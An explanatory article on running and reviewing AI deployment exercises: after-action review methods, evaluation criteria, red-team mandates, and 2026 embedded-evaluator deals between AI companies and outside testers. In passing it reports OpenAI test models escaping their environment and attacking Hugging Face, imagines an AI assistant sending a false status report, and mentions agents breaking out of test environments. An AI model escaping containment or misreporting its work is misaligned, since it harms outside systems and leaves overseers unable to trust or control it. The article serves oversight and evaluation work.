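# After-action and red-team review of AI deployment exercises

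## What AI deployment exercises and their reviews are

An AI deployment exercise is a planned event in which people, and sometimes AI systems, work through the release, use, restriction or failure of an AI system. It may be a tabletop discussion or a live test on working software. Companies and armed forces hold these exercises for roughly the same reason that schools hold fire drills. People may one day have only hours to make a decision they have never made before, and a rehearsal lets them make some of the mistakes when less is at stake.

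After an exercise, the organisers hold an after-action review to turn participants' impressions into changes. The review is a guided discussion of what was supposed to happen, what happened, what went right or wrong, and what to do differently. They usually follow it with an after-action report, a written account with findings and recommendations. Most of the method comes from the US Army, which developed it in the 1970s for mock battles.

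### Three forms of exercise

In a tabletop exercise (TTX), participants take assigned roles and talk through how they would respond to a facilitator's scenario, without operating any real system. The US Army held one, called AI TTX 2.0, at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike joined Army leaders for half a day. The scenario was a future Indo-Pacific crisis in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools would help its defenders, and the group also looked at policy gaps that slow the Army's adoption of AI.

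Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, none of them a specific product. That is mildly reassuring, since several of the companies present sell such products and the exercise could easily have produced a list of things to buy. The Army published only the number of items, so outsiders cannot check what became of them.

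A multi-turn simulation game makes players deal with the consequences of their decisions. Participants, often in competing teams, choose their actions. An adjudicator (a person, a rulebook or an AI system) decides what each action achieves, and everyone then chooses again in the new situation. Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI, works this way, with teams acting for governments and AI companies. For example, a company team might decide to withdraw a faulty model. In a tabletop exercise the discussion would then move on, but in a simulation game the team would have to play the next turn without the model, perhaps after a rival had taken its customers. Because the adjudicator invents these consequences, a reviewer has to examine the rulings as closely as the players' choices.

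A live red-team test is an attempt to make an AI system or its safeguards fail, under agreed limits. It uses real software, so it can do real damage if the limits do not hold. The technology news site CTech reported a 2026 disclosure by OpenAI that models OpenAI was testing had escaped their controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing what the models could do, not trying to break their safeguards, but the case illustrates a hazard that all live tests share. Tabletop exercises do not carry this hazard because participants only discuss a scenario. The reviewer of a live test has to check whether it stayed within its limits before assessing its findings.

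### What an exercise is for

Exercises of the same form can have different purposes. Organisers may want to train people, test a plan or system, or discover problems nobody has thought of yet. Each purpose needs a different review, which makes it hard to pursue all three in one afternoon.

If an exercise is for training, the reviewer compares what people did with a known standard, and the remedy for a shortfall is more practice. The Army defines its training objectives by the task, the conditions and the acceptable standard. One example in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (Garvin, 2000) is to hit a tank moving at 20 miles per hour over uneven terrain, at night, at 2,000 yards, with an 80% success rate. An AI company could similarly require its duty team to cut off a model's access to outside tools within 20 minutes of a confirmed alarm, on a weekend, with the manager unreachable.

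Suppose the team takes 50 minutes. That result is clear if the exercise was for training, but ambiguous if it was a test of the shutdown procedure, because the procedure may be bad or the team may never have read it. The reviewer of a test has to establish whether people followed the plan before blaming it. The organisers also need to write down the pass mark beforehand, and it helps if the judges are not the people who wrote the procedure. A frank conversation among the participants will provide useful evidence about a plan, but they are poorly placed to decide whether it passes.

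In a discovery exercise, which has no pass mark, the reviewer collects surprises and asks which of them could happen outside the exercise. Garvin gives an example from a real operation in Haiti, where the first American units to enter Port-au-Prince were surprised to find that delivering babies was an important part of their mission. They quickly wrote up a review so that every medic would get at least basic training in obstetrics. A few births were enough to show that the training was needed, but not to estimate how many births to expect. AI TTX 2.0 is closest to this kind of exercise, and its 19 items are best read as things to investigate.

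One purpose can lead to another over a series of reviews. Garvin also describes units in Haiti that at first had little success clearing guns from suspected rebel strongholds. In their first review, the soldiers noted that local people were frightened of the military police's German Shepherds, so in the next town they put the dogs in front, and cooperation improved. In a later review, they noticed that they had met no women during the sweeps, and one unit put a female commander visibly in charge. After a third, the soldiers stopped confronting people in the street and went from house to house. Garvin reports better results after every change, but without a comparison town, nobody can tell how much each change contributed or whether some towns were simply easier. Still, the soldiers tried each idea within days, sooner than most recommendations are acted on.

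### The four parts of an after-action review

The U.S. Army Combined Arms Center's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides the discussion into four parts, which the facilitator and the participants take in order:

1. They review what was supposed to occur, using the commander's intent, the training objectives and the tasks.
2. They establish what did occur, gathering as many points of view as they can, including that of the soldiers who played the enemy.
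3. They determine what was right or wrong with what happened, measured against the intent and the performance measures.
4. They determine how to do the task differently next time, and who is responsible for making each change.

The order matters. Garvin observes that many groups outside the Army skip to the diagnosis and then argue endlessly because they never agreed on the standard or the facts. Under the Army guidelines he cites, a group should spend about a quarter of its time on the plan and the facts together, another quarter on the reasons, and half on what to do next.

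For the third part, Garvin has the group ask why something happened, while the Combined Arms Center has it ask what was right or wrong. Reviewers of AI exercises need to ask both questions. A team that delays a release may have met its own safety standard only because somebody was on holiday, and a team that fell short may have acted sensibly on a false report.

Reviews can be formal or informal. Leaders plan a formal review six to eight weeks before the training, and the Combined Arms Center suggests 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, an hour for a company and about two hours for a battalion or larger unit. As an example of an informal review, the Center describes a squad leader who goes over a fight on the spot after the squad destroys an enemy observation post, using pinecones to represent the soldiers. The squad then applies what it learned in the rest of the exercise. Organisers of a simulation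 game could do the same between turns. This works very well for training, but it would spoil the result of a test because the later turns would show how people act after coaching.

### How the review replaced the critique

The Army insists that an after-action review is not a critique, because the critiques it once gave after mock battles worked poorly. According to *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), human umpires used to decide whether an assault had succeeded by weighing such things as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire gave the critique, an often negative lecture on the soldiers' performance. The soldiers resented it and had little reason to believe it, since it rested on opinion. By the early 1970s, the consensus was that the critique was doing more harm than good.

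The Army already had a better model in the group interviews that its historian S. L. A. Marshall began during the Second World War. Marshall had struggled to reconstruct battles from official records, so he began to gather the men who had fought as soon as the fighting stopped and question them as a group, leading them through the events. By the end of the war he and his colleagues had held more than 2,000 of these "interviews after combat" in the European theatre alone. Researchers at the Army Research Institute wanted the same factual, non-punitive tone for training.

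They also needed facts that nobody could dispute, which new equipment provided. The Army introduced a system in 1973 in which every soldier wore a numbered helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. A soldier "shot" an opponent by reading his number, firing a blank and reporting the number to a controller. Morrison and Meliza note that in early trials the participants met of their own accord to work out what had happened. The Institute built the first after-action reviews around this equipment in the mid-1970s, and in January 1979 it published *Improved Tactical Engagement Simulation Training Techniques*, with two programs for training people to conduct the reviews.

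The review differs from the critique in two ways. It relies on measurements instead of the umpire's opinion, and the participants, including the opposing force, reconstruct and explain the sequence of events themselves while the leader mostly asks questions. The Combined Arms Center argues that soldiers remember more of what they find out for themselves, and that a critique offers only one viewpoint and discourages candour. An AI company could easily adopt one of these practices without the other. For example, its director might lecture from complete logs, or the participants might talk openly without anyone knowing when the model went offline.

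The third part of the review is a judgement, even though the review is "not a critique". But the Army's fact sheet *After Action Reviews* rules out judging individual success or failure. An organisation therefore needs a separate procedure for deciding whether to discipline somebody or whether a model is safe enough to release. If it also uses the review to make these decisions, everyone in the room has a reason to keep quiet.

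The evidence from the method's early years is weaker than its reputation suggests. Morrison and Meliza report that the Institute's studies found the new training programs effective, but the researchers did not evaluate the reviews separately from the rest of the programs. Later research on debriefs partly fills this gap. The management writer Peter Senge, quoted in the fact sheet, holds that nearly every corporate attempt to adopt the practice has failed because people reduce it to a "sterile technique". He gives no count there, but his warning is a fair one for anyone planning to copy the four parts into a template.

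The method spread through the National Training Center, where the Army began staging force-on-force manoeuvres in 1982 with lasers that registered hits and misses. Garvin writes that the Army originally designed the reviews for such centres, but this is unlikely because he dates their introduction to the mid-1970s. Morrison and Meliza write that the Institute adapted an existing method to the Center, which fits the dates better. Garvin cites an estimate by the Army's chief of staff that line officers took a decade to accept the process fully. Garvin places the turning point in the Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers began holding reviews unprompted in the desert.

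The Army set out the practice in 1993 in Training Circular 25-20, *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews*. Morrison and Meliza quote its definition of the review as a professional discussion, focused on performance standards, in which soldiers discover for themselves what happened and why. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announced the current successor, TC 7-0.1, *After Action Reviews*. The newer circular keeps the idea of self-discovery and has a chapter on what follows the discussion, such as immediate retraining, revised operating procedures and lessons shared with other units. By January 2026 it was the first of four circulars that feed the results of one training event into the planning of the next, as the U.S. Army's *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026) explains.

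### Two meanings of "red team"

People use "red team" for two jobs. In the first, the team plays the adversary during the exercise, with its own aims, and tries to win. The Army's opposing force does this in mock battles, and so does a hacker whom an AI company hires to get past a model's safeguards in a live test. In the second, the team challenges a plan from outside the action, looking for weak assumptions and asking what would happen if they failed.

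A team that played the adversary can tell the reviewer what it tried, what nearly worked and what the defenders never noticed. Morrison and Meliza pass on the advice of L. E. Word, a former senior observer at the National Training Center, that the opposing force should attend the review because it brings the enemy's view of events and casualty figures that the unit would not otherwise know. They add that in most virtual exercises a computer generates the enemy, so no human opponent can attend. Organisers who let an AI system play the adversary will have the same problem and will have to rely on its logs. A team that challenged a plan leaves a list of objections, and the reviewer checks whether the plan's owner answered them.

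### What AI companies are said to rehearse

The most prominent recent report on exercises inside AI companies seems to use the second meaning. Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October 2026, reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately gaming out a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. (The American research organisation RAND has used the name "Day After" for its own series of crisis exercises.) The executives expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, internet connectivity, or even power and water. It might begin with a swarm of AI agents breaking out of a company's internal test environment, or with a criminal finding an unexpected use for a model already on the market. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened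 by the midterm elections, would then quickly try to shut AI down but would face serious obstacles, including the economy's current reliance on AI construction and the many models that anyone can already download.

Curi describes the work as "red-teaming for worst-case scenarios" and says it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. If that is right, much of the planning tests a political strategy. It is unclear from the story whether anyone at these companies is also rehearsing how to contain the agents or restore the power.

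OpenAI confirmed only part of this account. A spokesperson told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. This resembles a tabletop exercise. The spokesperson did not confirm that a public revolt is among the scenarios, and did not mention reviews or findings. Anthropic declined to comment. The rest of the account comes largely from people Curi does not name.

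The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, made its Preparedness team responsible for managing "safety drills". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had kept up preparedness work but no longer concentrated it in that team. In its statement to Axios, OpenAI did not say who now runs the drills or who reviews them.

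## Setting the aims, the criteria and the reviewers in advance

An after-action review begins with what was supposed to happen, so somebody has to write that down before the exercise. Otherwise the participants will decide what the plan was after they know how they did, and they will probably remember one that suits them. The organisers should also choose the reviewers early, because outsiders in particular need time to get access and to agree what they may publish.

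### From a vague aim to a checkable one

Suppose an AI company wants to rehearse how it would "respond responsibly to a dangerous capability". Almost any behaviour would satisfy this aim. A team that withdrew the model within an hour could claim success, and so could a team that held three careful meetings while customers went on using it. To make the aim checkable, the organisers have to fill in five parts:

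| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to act? | The safety lead on duty |
| Action | What must the lead do? | Suspend customers' access to the model and inform the head of research |
| Condition | In what circumstances? | An internal test shows that the model can break into a company network without human help. It is Saturday and the chief executive is unreachable |
| Deadline | By when? | Two hours after the lead receives the test result |
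| Evidence | What would show success or failure? | Success: the access log shows no customer requests after the deadline, and the head of research has a time-stamped message. Failure: either is missing |

The deadline is the part most likely to be arbitrary. The company should base it on how quickly somebody could misuse the model, even if its staff usually take longer. It should also decide beforehand what to do if the lead has a good reason to keep the model running, such as a hospital that depends on it. It could let the lead keep particular customers connected if the lead records the reason before the two-hour deadline.

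The evidence depends on the form of the exercise. A live exercise produces an access log, but in a tabletop exercise nobody suspends anything, so an evaluator can only check whether the lead, without help from the facilitator, names the right procedure and the engineer who can carry it out. A good answer shows that the lead knows the procedure, but not that the off switch works.

### How HSEEP gets from objectives to ratings

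American emergency planners have a standard method for writing such criteria, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) gives a model objective for the staff of a fictional Central City. They must send out a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it, using the city's notification system and following its emergency plan. FEMA wants every objective to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound (SMART). The Central City objective meets all five requirements but gives little detail about what evidence would show that the staff had achieved it. If the alert went out after 14 minutes with the wrong street name, the evaluator would have to consult the emergency plan to find out whether it counted.

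The planners then work from the objective down to a form that an evaluator can fill in. For the AI company, the steps might look like this:

1. The objective is for the duty team to contain a model with a dangerous capability.
2. The planners match the objective to a capability, meaning something the organisation has to be able to do. Here it is cutting off access to a model. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) explains that capabilities no longer have to come from the national list of "core capabilities", so the company can name its own.
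3. They set a capability target, which is the amount of the capability they require. FEMA builds it from a task, a size and a time: suspend access on all three cloud platforms within two hours.
4. They list the critical tasks, the separate actions needed to reach the target. The team has to confirm the test result, reach the engineer who controls access, suspend the accounts and inform the head of research.
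5. They put the targets and tasks into an exercise evaluation guide, a form with room for the evaluator's notes and ratings.

HSEEP's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013) has planners take the targets and tasks from the organisation's own plans and procedures, and list those sources on the evaluation form, which is useful if someone later disputes a rating. Planners write the tasks before the scenario, so that players get a chance to perform each one. They also word the tasks to suit the type of exercise. For example, players in a live exercise "establish" a joint command group, while players in a discussion only identify the agencies and positions that belong in it.

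The evaluator gives each target one of four ratings. The definitions below condense those in HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013), and the examples again come from the AI company's exercise.

| Rating | Objective achieved? | What else the evaluator saw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, performed without challenges | Yes | No harm to other activities, no added safety risk, rules followed | Access off after 90 minutes |
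| S, performed with some challenges | Yes | As for P, but with room for improvement | Access off after 90 minutes, after calls to two wrong numbers |
| M, performed with major challenges | Yes | Harm to other activities, added safety risk or a broken rule | Access off in time, along with an unrelated hospital service |
| U, unable to be performed | No | | Access off after three hours, or never |

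The Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) still uses the same four letters, but they leave out a lot of information. A team that broke the law but met the objective would get an M. A team that obeyed every rule but finished one minute late would get a U, the same as a team that never started. The choice between P and S depends partly on how hard the evaluator looked for something to improve. The 2013 form also has a box for a final rating of the whole capability, but no formula for combining the separate ratings. An evaluator should therefore write the actual time and what went wrong next to each letter, and a reader who sees only the final letter should ask for those details and the separate ratings.

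Riecker, a practitioner, says in *Improving the HSEEP Templates* that the only useful part of the guide is the first section, which contains the objective, targets, tasks and sources. That seems about right, because most of the benefit comes from making people agree on a target beforehand. A plain notebook is enough for the rest.

Tabletop exercises are harder to score. DomPrep, an emergency-preparedness publication, notes that they are not well suited to quantitative assessment and that the industry has no standard for judging their effectiveness. FEMA's sample feedback form asks participants how strongly they agree with eight statements, but DomPrep objects that these are general and not directly linked to the exercise's objectives. Participants may have enjoyed the exercise and learned a good deal but still be unable to contain the model.

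### The Army's outlines

The Army's equivalent of the evaluation guide is the training and evaluation outline. It lists the conditions, standard, steps and performance measures for each task, so its contents are much the same as the guide's. The main difference is that the Army sets the standard for each task and keeps the outlines on a shared training network, while each organisation writes its own HSEEP guide. HSEEP warns that one organisation's guide does not transfer to another.

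Each AI company writes its own plans, so a company that passes its own exercise may simply have set itself an easy target. A reviewer should look at the target before the rating and be wary of comparing one company's P rating with another's.

The two systems also differ in who sees the criteria. In its 2013 leader's guide, the U.S. Army has commanders give the outlines to both soldiers and observers. FEMA lists only evaluators as recipients of the evaluation guides and gives players the objectives. The Army's practice makes sense for training, because the soldiers are there to learn the standard. In a test, players who have read the task list may work through it without thinking about the crisis in front of them. An AI company that wants to test its plan could give the team the objective and withhold the task list.

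### When criteria hide discoveries

Fixed criteria are most helpful in training and in tests, partly because they let evaluators in different rooms compare notes. In a discovery exercise they can do harm, because evaluators tend to look for what is on the form, and a form written before the landing in Port-au-Prince would not have included delivering babies.

In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that applies wargaming practice to the grading of AI systems, Epstein (2026) cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin's warning that methods which assume people already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". Epstein argues that if designers tune an AI scoring guide until the graders agree with one another, the graders may miss behaviour that the guide does not cover, such as an honest refusal or a deceptive shortcut. He did not test this claim, but it is plausible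 in an exercise. Suppose an AI assistant helps the safety lead to suspend access in 80 minutes, but sends the head of research a false status report along the way. If the form has no box for false reports, every box would still get a P.

With little effort, the organisers can prepare for events that no criterion covers by leaving a page for them and assigning one evaluator who carries no checklist. They should investigate what that evaluator finds but not fail the team for it, because it would be unfair to apply a criterion that nobody had written when the exercise began.

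### What exercise designers agree on

Organisers with limited time have to divide it between setting aims and making the scenario realistic. The most direct evidence on this choice is a survey of expert opinion, *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* (Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues, 2025). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the group answered and then answer again. In the first round, 16 researchers and professionals named 40 features of discussion-based exercises. After two more rounds, they had reached consensus on 29 of them.

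The experts agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debriefing are critically important. They also agreed that fidelity (how closely an exercise resembles the real thing) and formal decision-making tools are not essential to a discussion-based exercise. An organiser with a week left should probably spend it on the objectives and the debriefing rather than on a mock news broadcast.

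This is weaker evidence than a trial because the study collected opinions from 16 people, some of whom presumably design exercises in the way they recommended. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that good design is difficult to test experimentally. Something "not essential" can still be useful, and the finding covers only discussions. A live test of an off switch needs a realistic off switch.

The panel did not agree on how much say an exercise's sponsor should have, how active facilitators should be, or how accountable the people responding to the crisis should be. The first and last disagreements bear directly on who reviews an exercise and what may happen to its participants.

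### Insiders and outsiders

Military and emergency planners choose reviewers mainly for what they know. FEMA wants evaluators with experience of the work they are watching. The U.S. Army allows reviewers from inside or outside the unit and puts experience above rank. For example, a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant makes a better observer of a tank platoon than a more senior sergeant who has not. But the Army tries to give outside observers at least the same rank as the leader they assess, which presumably makes it easier to tell that leader about a mistake.

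An AI company has good reasons to want insiders as reviewers. Someone who works there may know that the monitoring dashboard runs ten minutes late, or that the engineer named in the plan left in the spring. An outsider might need weeks to find this out. But the insider's next promotion may depend on the manager whose decision is under review. FEMA's arrangement has a milder version of this problem, because its lead evaluator sits on the planning team and so helps judge an exercise they helped design. Epstein describes designers of AI evaluations who "mark their own homework", and proposes an audit by someone who did not write the scoring guide.

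Outsiders have less to lose than insiders, but they may still have a lot to lose if the company is paying them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that external evaluators work without uniform rules and face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. A sensible division of labour is for insiders to help reconstruct what happened and for an outsider to make the final decision on the findings.

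Inside and outside reviewers need different kinds of access. An insider may already have a login but no permission to read another team's messages. Insiders also need a written assurance that managers will not retaliate over the findings. An outsider needs the plan as it stood before the exercise, the logs, and interviews with the people who made the decisions. For a tabletop exercise, it may be enough to attend and read the documents. A reviewer who receives only the final report cannot tell whether the facilitator gave the team the answers.

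Reviewers of live tests need much more access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes that incident investigators examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo concludes that outsiders need the same access as employees. It hoped to do this work itself, so it had an interest in that conclusion,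 but an outsider cannot review a company's procedures from a copy of its model.

### Blame, candour and accountability

FEMA tries to protect candour by having evaluators observe exercises "in a non-attribution environment", which in practice means not attaching names to remarks. But it also tells the analysts who reconstruct events to identify who made each decision. Recording roles instead of names partly reconciles the two, although everyone at the company will know who was the safety lead on the day.

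A promise of non-attribution covers how the organisers use their notes, but it does not by itself stop a court or a regulator from demanding them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". In such a case, exercise notes that record engineers admitting an off switch did not work could help the plaintiff. Legal protection varies from place to place, so before the exercise the company should ask its lawyers what confidentiality it can promise, then tell participants who may see the notes and how long it will keep them.

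Staff can become afraid to speak even without a formal rule against it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who, a spokesperson said, had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. His is a secondhand account from one side of the dispute, and outsiders cannot settle why OpenAI dismissed the three. Whichever side is right, a reviewer who interviews staff after such an episode should expect shorter answers.

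The case for accountability is that some faults are not honest mistakes. A manager may know that the off switch is broken and conceal it because repairs would delay a release. A promise that nobody will face consequences protects this manager as well as the engineer who dialled a wrong number. People outside the company, who would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model, can also reasonably expect somebody to answer for it.

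The argument for leniency is usually stronger in an exercise than in a real incident, because nobody has been hurt and the organisers invited people to make mistakes. The company can still fairly demand that a named person fix each fault by a set date. It can also list a few exceptions to leniency before anyone speaks, such as lying to the reviewers, knowingly exceeding the limits of a live test, or hiding a danger that exists outside the exercise. If one of these comes up, a separate disciplinary procedure should handle it and gather its own evidence. A live test that damages somebody else's systems is a real incident, so the case for leniency is weaker.

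### How far companies have kept the embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Such "embedded" evaluators work inside the company over a period and could review exercises as well as models. At the end of the month, both companies joined Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA in signing a voluntary White House accord with a looser promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

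On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. According to ITPro, METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fourth arrangement, in which six people from Apollo will spend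 four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards.

Apollo's access to OpenAI is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering.

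In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. On the published terms, he is right about Apollo at least, because employees do not normally need the company to pick which colleagues they may question. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

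The companies have also argued with evaluators over who controls publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, but it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before.

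OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes. Disclosing major redactions is a real safeguard, since readers will at least know that something is missing. They may not be able to judge whether it mattered, because a trade secret can also show how risky a model is.

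Money is also a problem, most obviously with Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Faculty would not meet that standard, however good its work may be. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Anthropic would not pay these evaluators directly, but it would still decide which ones to let in.

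## Designing the scenario and the red team's role

The organisers determine much of what a review can assess when they write the scenario and decide what the red team may do. Even a reviewer with full access to a company can judge only the decisions that people had a chance to make. For example, if an exercise begins when a model is already on the market, nobody will find out whether the executives would have held it back.

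### What to fix and what to leave open

Suppose an AI company rehearses the release of a new model. The day before launch, a test suggests that the model can break into hospital networks, and the executives have to decide whether to release it, delay it or hold it back.

The organisers have to fix some facts in advance, or the players will spend their time arguing about the premise. They can reasonably fix the test result and a rival's launch date, but they should avoid fixing the consequences of the players' own choices. If the script has the rival take half the company's customers after any delay, a reviewer cannot conclude from the exercise that delay loses customers, because the organisers decided that in advance.

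Organisers also have to decide which actions players can take. A menu of options makes teams easier to compare, but it leaves out whatever the organisers did not think of, such as releasing the model without its ability to run code. It is usually better to let players propose any action and to refuse only those their real counterparts could not take.

Each participant should receive only the information that someone in their role would have. The head of sales might know the rival's launch date, the safety lead might know that the test often gives false alarms, and the chief executive might know only what those two report. If everyone gets the same briefing, the exercise cannot show whether a warning would reach the person who needed it.

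The timing of injects (news or events that the organisers introduce during play) also matters. A second alarming test result can change the decision if it arrives an hour before launch, but ten minutes after launch it only makes the executives look careless. The organisers should record when they planned each inject and when the players received it, or a reviewer may blame a team for ignoring a message that the facilitator had not yet delivered.

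Anyone should be able to stop an exercise for safety. Only one named person should be able to pause or reset it for any other reason, such as a delay or a result the organisers dislike, and that person should record the time and the reason.

### A test for a steered scenario

A scenario is steered if the organisers have made one choice so attractive, or the others so foolish, that the players' decision reveals little about the players. The organisers can check for this before the run by asking three people who did not write the scenario to walk through it. One tries to hold the model back, one to delay it and one to release it. All three use only the information and powers that the players will have, and the exercise's adjudicator rules on their moves. Each then writes a few sentences defending the choice as a sensible executive might. If any of them cannot reach the assigned outcome or defend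 it credibly, the organisers rewrite the scenario.

| Choice | Steered version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint: hold the model back | The company goes bankrupt by Friday without the new revenue | The company loses a large contract but can pay its staff |
| Delay: test for longer | The exercise ends before any new test could finish | The facilitator can skip two weeks ahead to the new results |
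| Release: launch on time | The test proves that the model will shut down hospitals | The test gives many false alarms, and the company has some safeguards |

The three choices need not be equally attractive. A dangerous release should look dangerous, and most players may well reject it. An organiser who only wants to train people to withdraw a model can skip the test and begin with the order to withdraw, as long as nobody later cites the exercise as evidence that the company would give that order.

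Axios reported that AI companies were doing "day after" planning, which starts from a disaster followed by an attempt to shut AI down. This is a reasonable way to rehearse a response, but an exercise that starts there cannot show whether an earlier delay would have prevented the disaster.

### What the red team may do

A red team needs a written mandate before play begins, covering its goal, the resources and information it has, and what would count as a win. Its rules of engagement list the actions it may not take and name the person who can change the list. For example, a team attacking an AI company's safeguards might be allowed to deceive employees but not to touch customers' data.

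A red team can be free to win even under tight limits, as long as the organisers accept the result if it wins within its rules. They should also decide beforehand what will happen if it wins in the first hour, because they will then have a strong motive to ignore the win and continue the exercise for everyone who has gathered for it.

How separate the red team should be from the people it challenges depends on its job. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Guide* (2013) mainly covers teams that challenge a plan. Such a team works for the decision-maker and relies on critical-thinking techniques. It has to be independent of the staff who wrote the plan, but there is little reason to hide it from them, since it isn't trying to surprise them.

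The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework (2018) governs simulated attacks on the working systems of banks and other financial companies. One provider researches who might attack the bank and how, and red-team testers imitate those attackers. Nobody warns the bank's defenders, because surprise matters in these tests. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, manages its risks and can halt it, while staff at the financial authority oversee the process. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal account, so that they can test the next line of defence. Reviewers have to know about every leg-up, or they may credit the testers with a break-in that needed the bank's help.

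An AI company could use both approaches. A team following the British model could go through the draft shutdown procedure with the people writing it. Months later, testers following the TIBER-EU model could set off the alarm on a Saturday without telling the duty team, while two people elsewhere in the company stood ready to call off the test.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 shows what can happen when organisers promise a red team that it can win and then need it to lose. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise was meant to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. The hypothesis, as given in Myers's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), was that the American force of 2007 could do this against a determined enemy if it had a better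 headquarters, a fuller intelligence picture and the use of all national powers. The exercise cost $250 million and combined live troops with 42 computer models and simulations.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played a rogue commander in the Middle East and led a red team of 90 against a blue team of 350. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials, reports that General Buck Kernan, head of Joint Forces Command, had said publicly that the opposing force had "the ability to win here".

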